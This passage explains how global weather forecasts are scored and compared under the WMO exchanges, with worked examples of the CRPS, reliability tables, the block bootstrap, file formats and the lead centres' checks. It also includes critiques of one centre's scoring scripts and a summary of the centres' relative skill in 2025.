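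For rain, wind speed and cloud, centres also count how often the forecast and the observation passed fixed thresholds, such as 1, 10 and 50 millimetres of rain in 24 hours. CAWCR gives an invented year of daily rain forecasts for one place:

| | Rain observed | No rain observed |
|---|---|---|
| Rain forecast | 82 | 38 |
| No rain forecast | 23 | 222 |

The forecasts were right on 304 of 365 days (83%), but always forecasting dry weather would have been right on 260 days (71%) without any skill. Two other ratios are more useful. The forecasts predicted rain on 82 of the 105 rainy days (78%), and 38 of the 120 rain forecasts (32%) were false alarms. WMO asks for the counts so users can compute whichever ratio they need and see how many cases it is based on.

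### Spread and error of an ensemble

In the ensemble exchange, centres score the average of all the runs, called the ensemble mean, much like a deterministic forecast. They also report the spread, which is the standard deviation of the runs, or members, around that mean. The basic test is whether the spread matches the RMSE of the ensemble mean on average, as it should in a well-tuned ensemble (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*). If the spread is 30 metres and the RMSE is 45 metres, the ensemble is overconfident. For this comparison, the centre averages the squared spread over the region and then takes the square root, as it does for the RMSE.

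The ensemble variance and the mean squared error of the ensemble mean should match exactly only if the ensemble is infinitely large. If the real weather behaves like one more member, drawn from the same distribution with variance σ², the mean of N members has an expected squared error of σ²(N + 1)/N. The members' variance around that mean, if the centre divides by N, averages σ²(N − 1)/N. To compare the two, the centre has to multiply the variance by (N + 1)/(N − 1).

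Haiden and colleagues give this factor for "spread", which is right if "spread" means the variance. For the standard deviation, the correct factor is the square root of this one, about 1.02 for 50 members and 1.05 for 20. A centre that applied the full factor to the standard deviation of a 20-member ensemble would overstate its spread by about 5%.

An ensemble can be poor even if its average spread matches its average error perfectly. For example, an ensemble with a spread of 30 metres every day would pass the test if its error were 10 metres on calm days and 41 on an equal number of stormy ones. Its users could not tell from the spread which days were risky. Haiden and colleagues therefore also sort the forecasts into equally large groups by spread and calculate the average error in each group. They found that the global ensembles predicted the differences in error only moderately well at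 day one, but well by day six.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the error of the whole forecast distribution. Let F(x) be the share of members at or below the value x. Let H(x) be 0 below the value that occurred and 1 from that value upwards. The score is:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x)]² dx

Suppose four members forecast 10, 12, 14 and 16°C, and the temperature turns out to be 15°C. F changes only at the forecast values and H only at 15, so the integral is a sum of four rectangles:

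| Temperature range | F | H | Squared difference × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12°C | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 × 2 = 0.125 |
| 12 to 14°C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 × 2 = 0.500 |
| 14 to 15°C | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5625 × 1 = 0.5625 |
| 15 to 16°C | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 × 1 = 0.0625 |

The ensemble's CRPS is 1.25°C. For a single forecast of 13°C, the ensemble mean, F would be 0 below 13°C and 1 above it. The squared difference would be 1 between 13°C and the observed 15°C, so the CRPS would be 2°C, the same as the absolute error. Averaged over many cases, the CRPS of a single forecast is the mean absolute error. WMO therefore encourages centres to also send the CRPS for their deterministic forecasts, which puts deterministic and ensemble forecasts on the same scale.

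On some days the single forecast scores better than the ensemble. If the temperature had been 13°C, the single forecast would have scored 0 and the ensemble 0.75. But if 11, 13 and 15°C are equally likely, the ensemble averages 1.08 and the single forecast 1.33. Spreading the members out lowers the average CRPS only if the weather is that uncertain.

Hersbach's (2000) method splits the CRPS into a penalty for poor calibration and the score the ensemble could still reach if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated. A large penalty suggests that statistical correction of the output would help. If the second part is large, the forecasts need to carry more information about the weather. The speaker in CMC (2007), a seminar on the Canadian ensemble, used the split to measure reliability and resolution separately.

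Haiden and colleagues also turn the CRPS into a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's CRPS to that of a climatological forecast. If the climatological forecast scores 2°C and the ensemble 1.25°C, the skill is 0.375. The skill score makes it easier to compare places or seasons with different natural variability.

### Reading a reliability table

A reliability table shows whether events happen as often as the forecast probabilities imply. For one event, such as at least 1 millimetre of rain in 24 hours, a centre groups its forecasts by probability. It then counts the forecasts in each group and how many times the event followed. These are invented figures for 1,000 forecasts:

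| Forecast probability | Forecasts | Times it rained | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| 30% | 250 | 80 | 32% |
| 50% | 150 | 72 | 48% |
| 70% | 120 | 72 | 60% |
| 90% | 80 | 60 | 75% |

In a perfectly calibrated ensemble, the first and last columns would agree. Here they are close for middling probabilities, but the ensemble is overconfident at low and high ones. It rained on 15% of the days when the ensemble gave a 10% chance of rain, and on only 75% of the days when it gave a 90% chance.

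Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. It rained in 344 of the 1,000 cases, so a forecast of 34.4% every day would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have distinguished wet days from dry ones. A useful forecast also needs what CAWCR calls resolution, the ability to sort days into groups with different outcomes. The forecasts in the table have a fair amount of resolution, since the observed frequencies range from 15% to 75%.

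The Brier score measures both qualities together. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). Here it is 0.191, against 0.226 for the constant forecast of 34.4%, an improvement of about 15%. Replacing each probability with the observed frequency in its row would lower the score only to 0.187. So overconfidence adds little to the score in this example, and most of the remaining error comes from how often the ensemble gives middling probabilities.

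Centres send the tables rather than finished scores because the lead centre can derive several scores from the same counts. For example, a user who prepares for rain whenever the forecast probability is 50% or more would have been prepared in 204 of the 344 rainy cases (59%) and would have prepared needlessly in 146 of the 656 dry ones (22%). Repeating this for each probability threshold gives the relative operating characteristic, a curve of hit rate against false alarm rate. The counts can also be added across months without a special averaging rule.

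WMO requires the CRPS but only recommends the reliability tables. For temperature and pressure, it sets the tables' event thresholds at 1, 1.5 and 2 standard deviations above and below climatology, so the events are similarly rare in every climate.

### Averaging over a month

The centres compute scores every day and must combine them into monthly figures. WMO allows a plain average only for the linear scores, which are the mean error and the mean absolute error. For the others, a centre transforms each daily score, averages the transformed values and converts the result back.

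To average RMSE over several days, the centre averages the daily mean squared errors and then takes the square root. If the RMSE is 10 metres on one day and 30 on the next, the average is √[(100 + 900)/2], or 22.4 metres, not 20. Pooling all the errors from both days in one calculation would give the same value.

The centre averages correlations using the Fisher z-transform, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. A correlation of 0.9 becomes 1.472 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.549. Their average is 1.011, which converts back to 0.766, compared with a plain average of 0.7. The transform stretches the scale near 1, where a small rise in correlation means a large fall in the remaining error. On the z scale, the step from 0.95 to 0.99 is about 16 times as long as the step from 0.45 to 0.49.

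The choice of rule has a smaller effect in a typical month than in these examples, but it still matters. If daily RMSEs average 50 metres with a standard deviation of 10 metres, the correct monthly value is √(50² + 10²), or 51 metres. A centre that takes the plain average will appear 2% better than it should on RMSE and, if its correlations are positive, slightly worse than it should on anomaly correlation.

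*Computation of CBS scores for the Global NCUM using CDO* (Thota, Ashrit and colleagues, 2020) includes the scripts written to compute the exchange scores at India's National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting. The scripts take plain monthly averages of the daily RMSEs and correlations. They also place the European region between longitudes 190° and 208°, which is in the Pacific, and shift North America 15° to the east.

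The centre may have used a corrected version in practice. Thota and colleagues found that their results agreed well with other centres' scores, but they showed the comparison only for sea-level pressure in the two hemispheres and the tropics. That comparison could not have revealed a misplaced European box, and a 2% difference in RMSE is hard to see on a graph. Publishing the code made it possible to find both problems.

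A forecast is scored in the month it is for, so a ten-day forecast started on 25 January counts towards February.

### Why thirty days are not thirty independent tests

A monthly score comes from about 30 forecasts per start time, and another 30 days of weather would have given a different score. To judge whether one centre's lead is more than luck, a reader needs a confidence interval, a range showing how far the score could plausibly have moved by chance.

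The usual formulas for such an interval assume that the forecasts are independent, but those from successive days are not. A large high can sit over Europe for a week, and if a model handles it badly, several forecasts in a row will be poor. Five-day forecasts from Monday and Tuesday also start from similar analyses and cover much of the same weather.

If the correlation between daily scores is 0.5 for scores one day apart, 0.25 for scores two days apart, and so on, thirty days hold only as much information as ten independent ones. The interval should then be about 1.7 times as wide as the usual formula gives. *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, a memorandum on ECMWF's website, warns that standard corrections for this correlation are still too small and are unreliable for short samples.

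Geer (2016) tested the usual method on pairs of forecasts that differed only by a tiny numerical disturbance. Neither version was better, so every statistically significant difference was a false alarm. Across 1,885 pairs, an uncorrected t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages, produced too many false alarms.

### The block bootstrap

WMO suggests a different method, the block bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap draws days at random from the month, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. Doing this many times shows how much the score varies. Vallee and Vaillancourt (2010), in *Verification of a NWP model using a block bootstrapping method*, point out that this works only if the events are independent and the period is representative. The block bootstrap addresses the first condition by drawing runs of consecutive days, which preserves most of the dependence between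 neighbouring days.

The Manual takes its version from Candille, Cote and colleagues (2007), in *Verification of an Ensemble Prediction System against Observations*, and recommends blocks of three days. For a 30-day month, it works like this:

1. Divide the month into ten blocks of three days.
2. Draw ten blocks at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some blocks will come up several times and others not at all.
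3. Compute the score for the 30 days drawn, using the averaging rules above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. Sort the 1,000 scores. The 50th is the 5% limit and the 950th is the 95% limit.

The interval between the two limits contains the middle 90% of the resampled scores, although the labels make it easy to mistake for a 95% interval.

To compare two centres, the same procedure is applied to the difference between their scores. In step 2, both centres must get the same blocks. The table shows invented squared errors, in square metres, for five-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height:

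| Days | Centre A | Centre B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 200 |
| 4–6 | 1,700 | 1,750 | 50 |
| 7–9 | 2,000 | 2,300 | 300 |
| 10–12 | 2,600 | 2,700 | 100 |
| 13–15 | 3,400 | 3,800 | 400 |
| 16–18 | 3,600 | 3,850 | 250 |
| 19–21 | 3,000 | 2,950 | −50 |
| 22–24 | 2,400 | 2,750 | 350 |
| 25–27 | 2,000 | 2,150 | 150 |
| 28–30 | 1,700 | 1,950 | 250 |
| Month | 2,400 | 2,600 | 200 |

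Centre A has an RMSE of 49 metres and centre B has one of 51. Calculated separately for each centre, the intervals run from about 45 to 53 metres for A and about 47 to 55 for B. They overlap widely, so a reader might conclude that the month was too short to tell which centre did better.

But most of that uncertainty comes from a hard-to-forecast spell in the middle of the month, which raised both centres' errors. Taking the difference between the centres, as in the last column, removes this effect. One random draw might pick the third, seventh, first, seventh, tenth, fifth, second, ninth, fourth and seventh blocks, which gives an average difference of 130. Over many draws, the 5% and 95% limits are roughly 130 and 270. Zero is well outside this range, so A's lead is unlikely to be due to which days happened to fall in the month. For anomaly correlation, the same steps work on the differences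 between the daily z-values.

The lead centre needs daily scores to compute confidence intervals, because a monthly average does not show how the errors varied from day to day. WMO's 2012 draft said that the lead centre would compute the intervals from daily scores, while the 2024 text says it will do so if centres provide them. When a centre sends only monthly averages, readers therefore cannot tell whether its lead over another centre that month was due to chance.

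Three-day blocks may also be too short for some scores. The right length depends on how long the errors persist, which can differ between a one-day forecast of wind in the tropics and a ten-day forecast of height over Europe. Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence but leave fewer blocks to draw from. Whatever the block length, scores from one January can't represent other winters or other seasons.

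### Small improvements and many comparisons

Many useful changes to a forecasting system improve medium-range scores by less than 0.5%, according to Geer. With 60 forecasts, a change at day five has to exceed 1% to be significant at the 95% level. Since random variation in the average score shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, detecting a 0.5% change would take about 240 forecasts. Forecasts from two centres usually differ more from day to day than forecasts from two versions of one model, so comparing centres probably takes even more forecasts.

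Comparing many scores at once creates the opposite problem, because some differences will look significant by chance. If two centres are equally good, the 5% and 95% limits will exclude zero in about one comparison in ten. The exchange has roughly 2,000 combinations of variable, region, lead time and start time, so this would produce about 200 apparent leads. According to the ECMWF memorandum, the chance of at least one such false result is one in two across just three forecast experiments.

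ECMWF's *Scorecard* for January to March 2026 compares two versions of a forecasting model over 11 regions and ten lead times, and frames each difference that is significant with 95% confidence. Each combination of variable and score therefore has 110 boxes, and five or six of them would have frames by chance alone if the versions were equally good.

A cluster of framed boxes is stronger evidence than a single one, but weaker than it looks, because false results tend to cluster too. The regions overlap, and errors carry over from one lead time to the next. It is safer to choose one variable, region and lead time before looking at the results, or to check whether the same advantage appears in the following months.

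## Submitting, checking and publishing the scores

After each month, every centre sends the lead centre its scores for all forecasts that were for dates in that month. WMO sets no deadline beyond "as soon as possible". The surface exchange is the easiest to follow in detail because ECMWF has published the file layout and an example.

### The file

A centre sends one file for each weather variable and month. The name 201410_ecmf_tp24.svs, for example, would stand for October 2014, ECMWF and rain over 24 hours. Each line of the file is a record, which holds one score at one station as a series of keys and values. The first record in ECMWF's example is for a station in Prague:

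| Key | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| centre | Code of the centre | ecmf |
| model | The centre's own label for the model | 0001_fc |
| d | Year and month | 201410 |
| t | Hour the forecasts were for (Universal Time) | 0 |
| s | Lead time in hours | 24 |
| st | Station number | 11520 |
| lat, lon | Position of the station | 50.02, 14.38 |
| se, me | Height of the station and of the model's ground, in metres | 302, 248 |
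| par | Variable | tp24 (rain in 24 hours) |
| sc | Score | me (mean error) |
| ev | Event, for scores based on counts | na (none) |
| n | Number of observations | 31 |
| v | Value of the score | 0.95 |

The next record contains only a lead time of 48 hours and a value of 1.15. Any key that a record omits keeps its value from the previous record, so 1.15 is the mean error of the two-day forecasts at the same station in the same month. This rule keeps files short, but if a program sorts the lines or drops one, later values can end up under the wrong station or lead time.

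ECMWF also considered a layout with a fixed order of fields separated by vertical bars. That format would have been slightly easier to program but harder to extend, and the layout with keys was already close to the one used for upper-air scores.

The example also contains counts of how often forecast and observed rain exceeded 5 millimetres. An ECMWF draft of the format explains that these counts start with misses, not hits. A reader who assumed the usual order would read 16 hits and one miss as one hit and 16 misses.

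| | 24 hours ahead | 48 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 1 | 3 |
| Hits | 16 | 13 |
| Correct forecasts of no event | 12 | 11 |
| False alarms | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 31 | 31 |

Both columns cover the same 31 days at the same station, so they should have the same number of days with more than 5 millimetres of observed rain. But hits and misses add up to 17 in the first column and 16 in the second. ECMWF probably made up the figures to illustrate the layout, since 5 millimetres is not one of WMO's thresholds for 24-hour rain. In a real file, the mismatch would indicate an error, which readers could not have detected from a finished score such as a hit rate.

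The two heights also let readers undo the height correction to temperature forecasts. The station is 54 metres above the model's ground, so in a temperature file the centre would have lowered its forecasts by 0.35 degrees before scoring them. Readers can add 0.35 degrees to the mean error to get the mean error of the uncorrected forecasts.

### The upload and the checks

The centre uploads the file to a folder on an ECMWF server. According to ECMWF, a program regularly scans this folder and checks the syntax of each new file. If a file passes, the program moves it to the centre's archive folder and imports its contents into a database of scores.

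A syntax check can find a misspelt key or a missing value, but not a wrong number in the correct format. WMO therefore also requires the lead centre to monitor the scores it receives and to consult the centre concerned if any are missing or suspect. The Manual does not define "suspect", so the lead centre's staff decide which scores to question.

Some useful tests need no knowledge of the weather. The four counts must add up to the sample size, and the number of observed events must be the same at every lead time if the days are the same. The RMSE cannot be smaller than the mean absolute error, which cannot be smaller than the absolute value of the mean error. Other tests take some judgement. Errors should normally grow with lead time, for instance, and a sudden jump from one month to the next needs an explanation.

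The upper-air scores follow a similar route. In January 2011 the coordination group decided to replace the monthly e-mails with comma-separated files on an ECMWF server. WMO wanted a format that programs could read more easily and that would require little technical work from the centres. Under the same plan, centres would send daily scores in monthly batches and ECMWF would compute the monthly averages.

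The Japan Meteorological Agency is the lead centre for ensembles, and its *Guideline on the exchange and use of EPS verification results* (2024) describes the procedure. A centre first registers the network address of its computer and receives a login. It then uploads up to three text files a month: one for the ensemble mean and spread, one for the CRPS and one for the reliability tables. The files appear on the agency's public website within a day.

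The centre corrects a mistake by uploading a new file with the same name, which overwrites the old one. Someone who downloaded the scores earlier cannot tell that they have changed. An exchange that people use to settle disputes would do better to keep both versions and record the date and reason for each correction.

The agency's format also marks a missing CRPS for the control forecast with the value −1. CRPS is never negative, so a program can detect these values, but one that doesn't check for them will include the −1 in an average and make the centre look better than it is. ECMWF's surface format avoids the problem by using the word "nil" or leaving the record out.

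### The lead centre's duties

WMO requires the lead centre for deterministic forecasts to:

- run a system where centres can deposit their scores automatically, and give access to these scores
- keep an archive, so that it can show trends
- monitor the scores and follow up missing or suspect data
- collect information once a year on how each centre applies the standard and what has changed in its model
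- supply the climatology and the station lists, and keep them up to date
- publish current plots of the results, the instructions for computing the scores, and contact details for feedback.

WMO also recommends that the lead centre provide standard software for computing the scores, which the 2012 draft had only made optional. The guidance for participants on ECMWF's wiki covers score definitions, file formats, uploading and the climatology, but lists no scoring software. WMO had asked for more in an earlier exchange, for seasonal forecasts, in which the lead centre was to publish its scoring code and check with each forecasting centre that the results looked right before putting them online (WMO, 2003).

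The yearly declaration helps explain jumps in a centre's scores, which can come from a better model, a new station list or a corrected scoring program. Centres must report all such changes to the lead centre. They must also describe their forecasting systems on a public website and update the description after every significant change. But WMO does not require anyone to publish the declarations about scoring, so an outsider can learn of a new model more easily than of a new way of computing the RMSE.

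WMO requires centres to send the same yearly declaration for ensembles, but does not list collecting it among the lead centre's duties. A centre that forgot to send one might therefore never get a reminder.

### What happens when a centre does not submit

The lead centre can ask for missing scores but cannot enforce the request. WMO otherwise relies mainly on centres to report themselves. A centre that falls short of a mandatory requirement must notify WMO and publish the fact on a website. If the matter reaches the World Meteorological Congress or the Executive Council, that body must reconsider the centre's designation, which is its official status in WMO's forecasting system. A centre that stopped sending scores could in principle lose this status, but the process is slow and its outcome uncertain.

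WMO also names a body to monitor compliance for each activity in the Manual. For coordinating verification, that body is an expert team on operational weather forecasting, which reports to a standing committee and to INFCOM. The 2012 draft gave this task to the Coordination Group on Forecast Verification, whose chair, Richardson, would have led the oversight of his own employer's work as lead centre. A different team is a better choice, provided the lead centre's staff don't dominate it as well.

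WMO also recommends that national services that receive a centre's forecasts verify them over their own areas, using the standard scores, and send the results to the centre. This outside check could reveal that a centre's published scores were inflated, but it depends on services that often have few staff to spare.

Gaps in the scores have lasted a long time. In November 2010 CBS asked all centres that produce ensembles to send their scores to the Japan Meteorological Agency. The agency's public site, *Lead Centre on Verification of Ensemble Prediction System*, cites the 2023 edition of the Manual and still carries a notice that some centres' results are unavailable.

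### Which centres take part

The best public record of participation in the upper-air exchange is WMO's progress table from May 2012:

| Centre | New scoring procedures | Routine scores in the new file format | Access to the common climatology |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | Since 2010 | Since January 2012 | Yes |
| Canada | Partly since October 2011 | Autumn 2012 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Mostly since January 2012 | November 2012 | Yes |
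| Russia | Against analyses since January 2012 | July 2012 | Yes |
| Japan | July 2012 | July 2012 | Yes |
| South Korea | July 2012 | August 2012 | Yes |
| United States (NCEP) | July 2012 | November 2012 | Yes |
| India | October 2012 | October 2012 | No entry |
| Australia | November 2012 | November 2012 | Yes |
| France | December 2012 | December 2012 | Yes |
| Germany | No entry | No entry | Yes |
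| China | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Brazil | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| United States (Navy) | No entry | No entry | No entry |

Dates after May 2012 are the centres' estimates. A centre with an empty entry may still have done something, because the coordination group asked the WMO Secretariat to send the table to all the centres to complete.

It is harder to tell which centres submit scores now. ECMWF's instructions for surface scores give codes for 11 centres as examples, all those in the table except China, Brazil and the US Navy. The Japanese agency accepts files under 13 names, which cover every centre in the table except the US Navy. But a code or name shows only that the lead centre is ready to receive a centre's files.

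Published comparisons are better evidence of which centres contribute. The 2025 evaluation by Haiden and colleagues uses the exchanged scores to compare ECMWF with other centres, and reports that the German weather service often has the lowest one-day errors against radiosondes for some variables. So Germany, which had given no dates in 2012, was contributing by then. A lead centre could make this clear for every centre by publishing a monthly table of the scores each had sent.

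### Who can see the results

In January 2011 the coordination group left open whether the results would be public or only for WMO members. A year later ECMWF was running a test website where users could select a region and a score, show or hide centres, and click on a curve to see its values. In May 2012 the group recommended giving all WMO members access through their WMO accounts.

The exchange has since become more open. ECMWF's lead-centre site has a public front page, and ECMWF's open charts include *Verification of other centres (upper air)*, which compares scores for 500 hPa height. The underlying files are on a server that requires a login. The Japanese agency publishes plots and monthly tables, although the tables belong to the centres that sent them. Outsiders can therefore see the upper-air results easily, but need an extra step to get numbers for a new calculation.

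### How an Indian centre checked its scores

A centre that has just written its scoring program needs to check that it is correct. Thota and colleagues did this at their centre in India by computing scores for January to March 2019 and July 2019 to April 2020, uploading them to ECMWF's server and plotting them against other centres' scores.

The RMSE curves matched well. India's anomaly correlations for sea-level pressure were slightly higher than those of other centres in the tropics from day seven onwards, but lower in the southern hemisphere at longer lead times. Thota and colleagues suggested that the differences were larger in the south because observations are scarce there. This is plausible, since models can differ more where they have little data. But this kind of comparison can't distinguish a difference in the forecasts from a mistake in the program.

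Besides the misplaced regions and plain averages, the printed scripts depart from the rules in two other ways. WMO prescribes area-weighting for converting forecasts to the common grid, but the scripts use bilinear interpolation, which estimates each value from the four surrounding points. They also extend the tropics to 21° north and south instead of 20°. On the common grid, this adds two rows of points that belong to the hemispheres and make up about 7% of the enlarged region. Weather varies more there than near the equator, so the extra rows may have contributed to the unusual tropical correlations.

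A shared test case would be a much stronger check. The lead centre would give every participant the same small set of forecasts and analyses, along with the correct scores for each region. Any difference in the scores would then come from the participant's program. An error such as placing the European region in the Pacific would show up on the first run. WMO's list of duties includes standard data and recommends standard software, but it doesn't include such a test.

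The mistake in averaging would also not have mattered if the Indian centre had sent daily scores and ECMWF had computed the monthly averages, as planned in 2011.

### Scores, counts or whole forecasts

WMO's exchanges differ in how much the centres hand over, and this determines what anyone else can work out later.

| Exchange | What the centres send | What others can compute from it | What they cannot compute |
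|---|---|---|---|
| Upper air | Average scores for nine regions | Averages over several months, and the variance of the errors | Scores for other regions or for a common set of stations |
| Surface weather | Scores and counts for each station | Scores for any group of stations, and any score based on the counts | Results for other thresholds or single days |
| Ensembles | Average scores and reliability tables for three regions | Several probability scores for fixed events | Results for smaller regions or other events |
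| Ocean waves | Whole forecast fields | Any score, if they have access to the fields | Almost nothing new, if they see only the published scores |

Regional averages are the simplest to handle. The mandatory comparison with analyses produces several thousand numbers a month, and WMO wanted a procedure that was easy to carry out. But all the choices have to be right before the averaging, because nobody can correct the scores afterwards if two centres used different stations.

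For surface weather, WMO chose separate scores for each station so that forecasters could see how a model performs at the places they care about, comparisons would be more transparent and flexible, and nobody would have to maintain a common station list. Centres may use different stations, as long as each has data for at least 90% of the period. Anyone comparing two centres uses only the stations that both used.

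An example shows why this last step is essential. Suppose centre A reports temperature errors at three stations, with RMSEs of 1, 2 and 3 degrees, and centre B reports only the first two, with RMSEs of 1.1 and 2.1 degrees. All stations have the same number of observations. A is better at both shared stations, but its overall RMSE is 2.16 degrees and B's is 1.68, because only A's includes the third station. Over the two shared stations, A's RMSE is 1.58 degrees, which is lower than B's.

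This flexibility makes the files much larger. Under the mandatory rules, a ten-day forecast produces 342 records per station for each daily start time. A centre that scored two runs a day at 5,000 stations would send about 3.4 million records a month. Users also have more work to do and can make new mistakes. WMO advises them to group stations with similar climates, for example, because 10 millimetres of rain in a day is ordinary in some climates and rare in others.

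Station scores don't solve every problem of comparability either. Differences in screening remain, and monthly counts don't show which days' forecasts went wrong, information needed for a block bootstrap.

The reliability tables for ensembles contain counts too, but for whole regions. The Japanese agency's guideline includes a sample for its own 25-member ensemble from October 2003. The event is sea-level pressure more than 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the northern hemisphere, one day ahead. These are four of the 26 rows, with rounded counts:

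| Members forecasting the event | Event occurred | Event did not occur | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 55,781 | 0.04% |
| 12 | 55 | 167 | 25% |
| 24 | 305 | 42 | 88% |
| 25 | 1,706 | 58 | 97% |

The original counts have decimals because each grid point is weighted by its area. When 12 of the 25 members (48%) forecast high pressure, it occurred only 25% of the time, so the ensemble's probability was too high in these cases. Anyone can use a spreadsheet to calculate the Brier score from the full table. It is 0.016, compared with 0.052 for a constant forecast of 5.5%, the overall frequency of the event.

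The sample also passes the consistency test that ECMWF's surface example fails. The tables for forecasts one and two days ahead both total about 3,675 occurrences and 63,629 non-occurrences, as they should if both cover the same dates.

Each table covers only one event, so centres have to compute the CRPS themselves. Users also cannot extract the results for Europe from a table for the northern hemisphere.

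The Japan Meteorological Agency also specifies that a centre should score its complete ensemble system, as it advises its users to use it. If a centre tells users to combine the members of two successive runs, it must score the combination, but it may not apply any statistical correction first. The file names allow one centre to report scores for another centre's ensemble, so independent scoring is possible within the exchange if the scoring centre can obtain the other's forecasts.

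In the ocean-wave exchange, ECMWF computes the scores, rather than each centre computing its own. The centres send ECMWF their forecasts of wave height, period and direction and of the wind over the sea, and ECMWF compares them with measurements from about 400 buoys and platforms. CBS recommended ECMWF for this role in 2016. Haiden, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues report in *WMO Lead Centre for Wave Forecast Verification established at ECMWF* that 14 centres were sending forecasts regularly by October 2019 and four more were preparing to.

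Their main argument for exchanging forecasts is flexibility. ECMWF can add a new score or new observations, such as those from drifting buoys, without asking every centre to change its programs. Waiting for each centre to update its programs is slow. The 2012 table shows that most were still working on the new upper-air scores 18 months after CBS had endorsed them. With an archive of forecasts, the lead centre can also apply a new score to earlier years. It uses the same program and the same buoys for everyone, which removes differences in how centres calculate their scores.

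Central scoring may also make it easier for smaller services to join, because they don't need to write and maintain a scoring program. They still have to deliver their forecasts in a common format, and ECMWF helped centres with the conversion. The wave exchange includes Denmark, Spain, Italy and Argentina, none of which is in the upper-air table.

The lead centre bears most of the burden. A global forecast of six fields at 40 lead times on a quarter-degree grid contains about 250 million numbers, including those for points over land. Haiden and colleagues report 10 to 15 data problems a month, most often files that were incomplete or corrupted after a change at the sending centre. They warn that the lead centre cannot keep up the work in the longer term unless that number falls.

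Central scoring also concentrates control in one centre. WMO requires the wave lead centre to give access to the scores, but not to the forecasts behind them. Other centres therefore have to trust ECMWF's program and its choice of buoys, unless they can obtain the forecasts separately. ECMWF also competes in this exchange, and Haiden and colleagues acknowledge that the lead-centre role lets it see immediately where its wave forecasts are weaker than others. A neutral host would remove this advantage, but it might lack the archive and the 20 years of experience that made ECMWF a natural choice. Another solution would be to publish the forecasts after a delay, if the centres agreed.

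WMO already uses whole forecasts, rather than scores alone, in some other verification work. The Manual prescribes them for verifying tropical cyclone forecasts, and by 2012 ECMWF was scoring rain forecasts sent to it by the Japanese, American and British centres. In 2025, ECMWF set out a common format for both forecasts and analyses for the Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project. With both in one archive, researchers could score each centre's forecasts against every other centre's analysis and measure how much better a centre scores against its own.

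## Reading the shared record of forecast skill

Anyone can now look up how the leading weather centres' forecasts compare, but the charts are easy to misread. A centre's curve can rise because its forecasts improved, because the weather was easier to predict, or because the method of calculating the scores changed.

### Skill measured in days

ECMWF expresses several of its main scores as lead times, such as the number of days until the anomaly correlation of 500 hPa height in the northern hemisphere falls to 80%. If that number rises from 6.5 to 7, users get a forecast of the same quality half a day earlier.

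Comparisons between centres need a higher threshold because some centres' forecasts end sooner than others. In the 2025 evaluation, Haiden and colleagues chose 86%, which every centre's forecast reaches before it ends. These invented correlations show how to read such a chart:

| | Centre A | Centre B |
|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | 0.890 | 0.875 |
| Day 6 | 0.830 | 0.800 |

If the correlation falls evenly between the two days, it reaches 0.86 after 5.5 days for centre A and 5.2 days for centre B, so A leads by 0.3 days. At a threshold of 0.83, A would lead by 0.4 days (6.0 against 5.6), so the lead depends partly on the threshold. *ECMWF forecast performance* (Haiden, 2024) used 85% for a similar chart, so small differences between the leads in the two charts mean little.

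Most charts show 12-month averages, which remove seasonal variation but are slow to reflect change. ECMWF introduced a major upgrade, Cycle 49r1, on 12 November 2024. The last 12-month average in the 2025 evaluation runs from August 2024 to July 2025, so it includes more than three months of forecasts from the old version and cannot show the upgrade's full effect.

### How far apart the centres are

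The comparison by Simmons and Hollingsworth ended in 2001. *Verification scores including polar verification* (Thépaut, 2015), presented to the Working Group on Numerical Experimentation that March, covers the scores since 2000. The gaps between centres had narrowed and then levelled off when forecasts were measured against each centre's own analysis, but were still narrowing when forecasts were measured against observations. Thépaut singled out the American centre NCEP for its progress in six-day forecasts and Météo-France for its progress in two-day forecasts. The ensembles still differed widely.

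Ten years later, ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), led the other centres by about a third of a day at the 86% threshold. Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues (2010), in *A new equitable score suitable for verifying precipitation in numerical weather prediction*, report that, on the same score, ECMWF's eight-day forecast in 2008 was as good as its five-and-a-half-day forecast in 1980. That is a gain of 2.5 days in 28 years, so a third of a day corresponds to nearly four years of progress at that rate. Machine-learning models in the same chart lead the IFS by a similar margin.

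ECMWF's lead is clearest in forecasts of the upper air several days ahead. Other centres often do better closer to the ground and at shorter lead times. The table summarises the standings in the 2025 evaluation. Some rows use forecasts from TIGGE. *TIGGE at 20* (Lock, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) describes TIGGE as a shared archive of ensemble forecasts from 13 centres that has received data since October 2006.

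| What is compared | Origin of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 500 hPa height, both hemispheres, against own analysis | WMO exchange | ECMWF leads at two and six days |
| Height, temperature and wind, northern hemisphere and Europe, against radiosondes | WMO exchange | ECMWF best overall, Germany slightly ahead at day one for some variables |
| Tropical wind at 850 hPa, against own analysis | WMO exchange | ECMWF does not lead at two days |
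| Tropical wind, against radiosondes | WMO exchange | ECMWF has the smallest overall error |
| Rain, single forecast | Forecasts held by ECMWF | ECMWF leads from day two |
| Rain, ensemble | TIGGE | ECMWF leads from day five, weaker before that |
| Temperature near the ground, ensemble | TIGGE | Germany leads at short range, ECMWF later |
| Wave height outside the tropics | WMO wave exchange | ECMWF leads |

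The two rows on tropical wind show why a reader should look at both kinds of reference data. ECMWF keeps its lead in only one of the two comparisons, although the forecasts are the same. Haiden and colleagues explain that results in the tropics are more sensitive to how each centre makes its analysis.

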